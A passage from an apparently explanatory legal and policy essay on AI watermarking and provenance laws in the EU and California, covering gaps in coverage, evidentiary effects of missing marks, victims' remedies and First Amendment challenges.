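Large AI companies mostly seem willing to comply. Around 190 organizations had signed the EU code, according to Anthropic, and most files in the September 2026 test of popular tools carried a detectable mark. However, someone planning to defame a principal can choose a tool that doesn't add marks.

Open models are the easiest way around the EU's marking rule. A company that releases a complete open-source image generator must mark its output, but one that releases only the underlying model need not, because the European Commission treats the model as a component and merely encourages its developer to add marks. The rule also doesn't cover someone who downloads that model and uses it at home for personal reasons. That person can make and post a fake without anyone, including the model's developer, having had a legal duty to mark it.

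California tries to limit unmarked generators by regulating the sites where people download models. From January 2027, these sites can't knowingly offer a generator that doesn't embed the required hidden data. This could make unmarked generators harder for beginners to find, but it won't affect copies people already have, and a skilled user may be able to remove the marking step from the software. The Act's other marking duties apply only to companies with over a million monthly users, so they may never cover a small face-swapping app.

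For foreign tools, enforcement is a bigger problem than legal scope. The EU rules apply to companies anywhere if people use their output in the EU, though the Commission would not apply them to a foreign company merely because of incidental or unforeseeable use there. A regulator can fine a large foreign company that does business in Europe, but it has much less power over an operator as hard to find as ClothOff's.

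### When a mark is missing

Marking rules can also make an unmarked fake more believable. In an experiment with news headlines, Pennycook, Bear, Collins and Rand (2020) put warnings on only some of the false headlines. People who saw these warnings rated the unlabeled false headlines as more accurate than people who saw no warnings did. The effect was small, and the study tested headlines rather than videos, but viewers could easily assume that a video without an AI label is real.

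The assumption becomes more reasonable as more companies comply. In the earlier hypothetical set of clips, only a quarter of the fakes had a mark, and about 8.5% of the clips that the detector didn't flag were synthetic. If 90% of the fakes had a mark, that figure would fall to about 1.2%. Viewers could reasonably trust unflagged clips more on average, but many of the remaining fakes would come from people who had deliberately avoided marks. The poster of the principal's video could then argue more persuasively that it must be real. A judge should give that argument little weight, because the average for all clips doesn't apply to one that someone has sworn is fake.

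Provenance laws could also make genuine recordings easier to dismiss as fake. Under California's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.3.3*, new phones from 2028 will by default store their maker, model and the time in recordings. The hospital employee might turn this off, because the time and phone model could narrow down who made the recording. Once most genuine recordings have such data, the manager could cite its absence as a sign that the recording is fake.

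### Suing over a missing mark

None of these laws expressly lets the person shown in a fake sue over a missing mark. In the EU, anyone affected can complain to the authority that supervises the company, and the authority may investigate and impose a fine. Fines imposed by the AI Office go to the EU budget. In California, only government lawyers, such as the attorney general, can seek the $5,000 penalties. If failing to mark files counted as one violation per day, a full year of violations would cost a company about $1.8 million, which a large AI company could easily afford.

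A victim could try to use a marking law indirectly. In California, she might argue that breaking the Act was evidence of negligence. In Germany, people can claim damages when someone breaks a statute meant to protect individuals, but no court seems to have decided whether Article 50 is such a statute. The EU's new Product Liability Directive, which applies to products sold from December 9, 2026, treats software as a product and covers medically recognized psychological harm.

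In any of these cases, she would have to prove that the missing mark caused her injury. Most parents who saw the principal's video would never have checked it for a watermark, so a mark wouldn't have prevented much of the damage. It might have let her prove sooner that the video was fake, or find the toolmaker before it deleted its logs, but a court would find it hard to value the loss of those chances.

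### Compelled speech

In the United States, the First Amendment generally limits the government's power to compel speech as well as to restrict it. In *Riley v. National Federation of the Blind* (1988), the Supreme Court struck down a requirement that professional fundraisers tell potential donors what share of past donations had reached the charities. In 2024 the Ninth Circuit, which covers California, ruled against parts of a state law that made social media companies report how they define and moderate categories such as hate speech. An opponent of the AI Transparency Act could argue that it similarly forces AI companies to make statements, and puts those statements inside their customers' work.

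Defenders of the Act would rely on *Zauderer v. Office of Disciplinary Counsel* (1985), in which the Supreme Court let states require advertisers to disclose purely factual and uncontroversial information to prevent deception. A mark recording which system made a file, and when, is clearly factual. But an anonymous video isn't an advertisement, and courts disagree about how far *Zauderer* extends beyond advertising. The case fits the AI company, which is selling a product, better than the person using it.

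The Act's protection for personal data also helps it against a First Amendment challenge. The Ohio law in *McIntyre* required authors to identify themselves, whereas the hidden data California requires identify the software. If the Act required the user's name, it would raise nearly the same objection as the Ohio law.

The Act also lets users decide whether to add a visible label, since the generator only has to offer one. That avoids most of the problem that led a court to strike down AB 2839, California's election deepfake law, which made satirists display a prescribed disclaimer. The choice will matter less from January 2027, when large platforms must detect the hidden data and make it clearly available to viewers, so a satirist who declined the visible label may still find one next to their video. Platforms could object that the state is compelling their speech too, although a note beside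 a video interferes with the joke much less than large text across the screen.

### Who bears the burden

Another criticism is that marking burdens honest users most, because people who mean harm can avoid it. Walter Pasquarelli, a researcher at Cambridge, points to evidence that people engage much less with media once they know AI made it, according to Uuk's summary of a POLITICO report. A small business that labels its AI-made advert could therefore lose customers to a competitor that doesn't. Someone who uses a synthetic voice because of a disability might face suspicion about their own words.

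The EU exempts tools from its marking requirement if they only assist with standard editing or don't substantially change what the user supplied, and the hidden data California requires doesn't affect how a file looks. But a label that says only "AI" may not tell viewers whether they are seeing an invented scene or a translation of a real speech. An early draft of the EU code distinguished fully generated from AI-assisted content, but the final version dropped the distinction, and its icon for AI-modified content is voluntary.

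The critics also assume that people who mean harm are careful. The makers of the Pikesville recording and the Biden robocall both appear to have used ordinary commercial voice generators. People like them would probably not look for an unmarked model, and investigators could use an automatic mark to find out within a day which company to subpoena.
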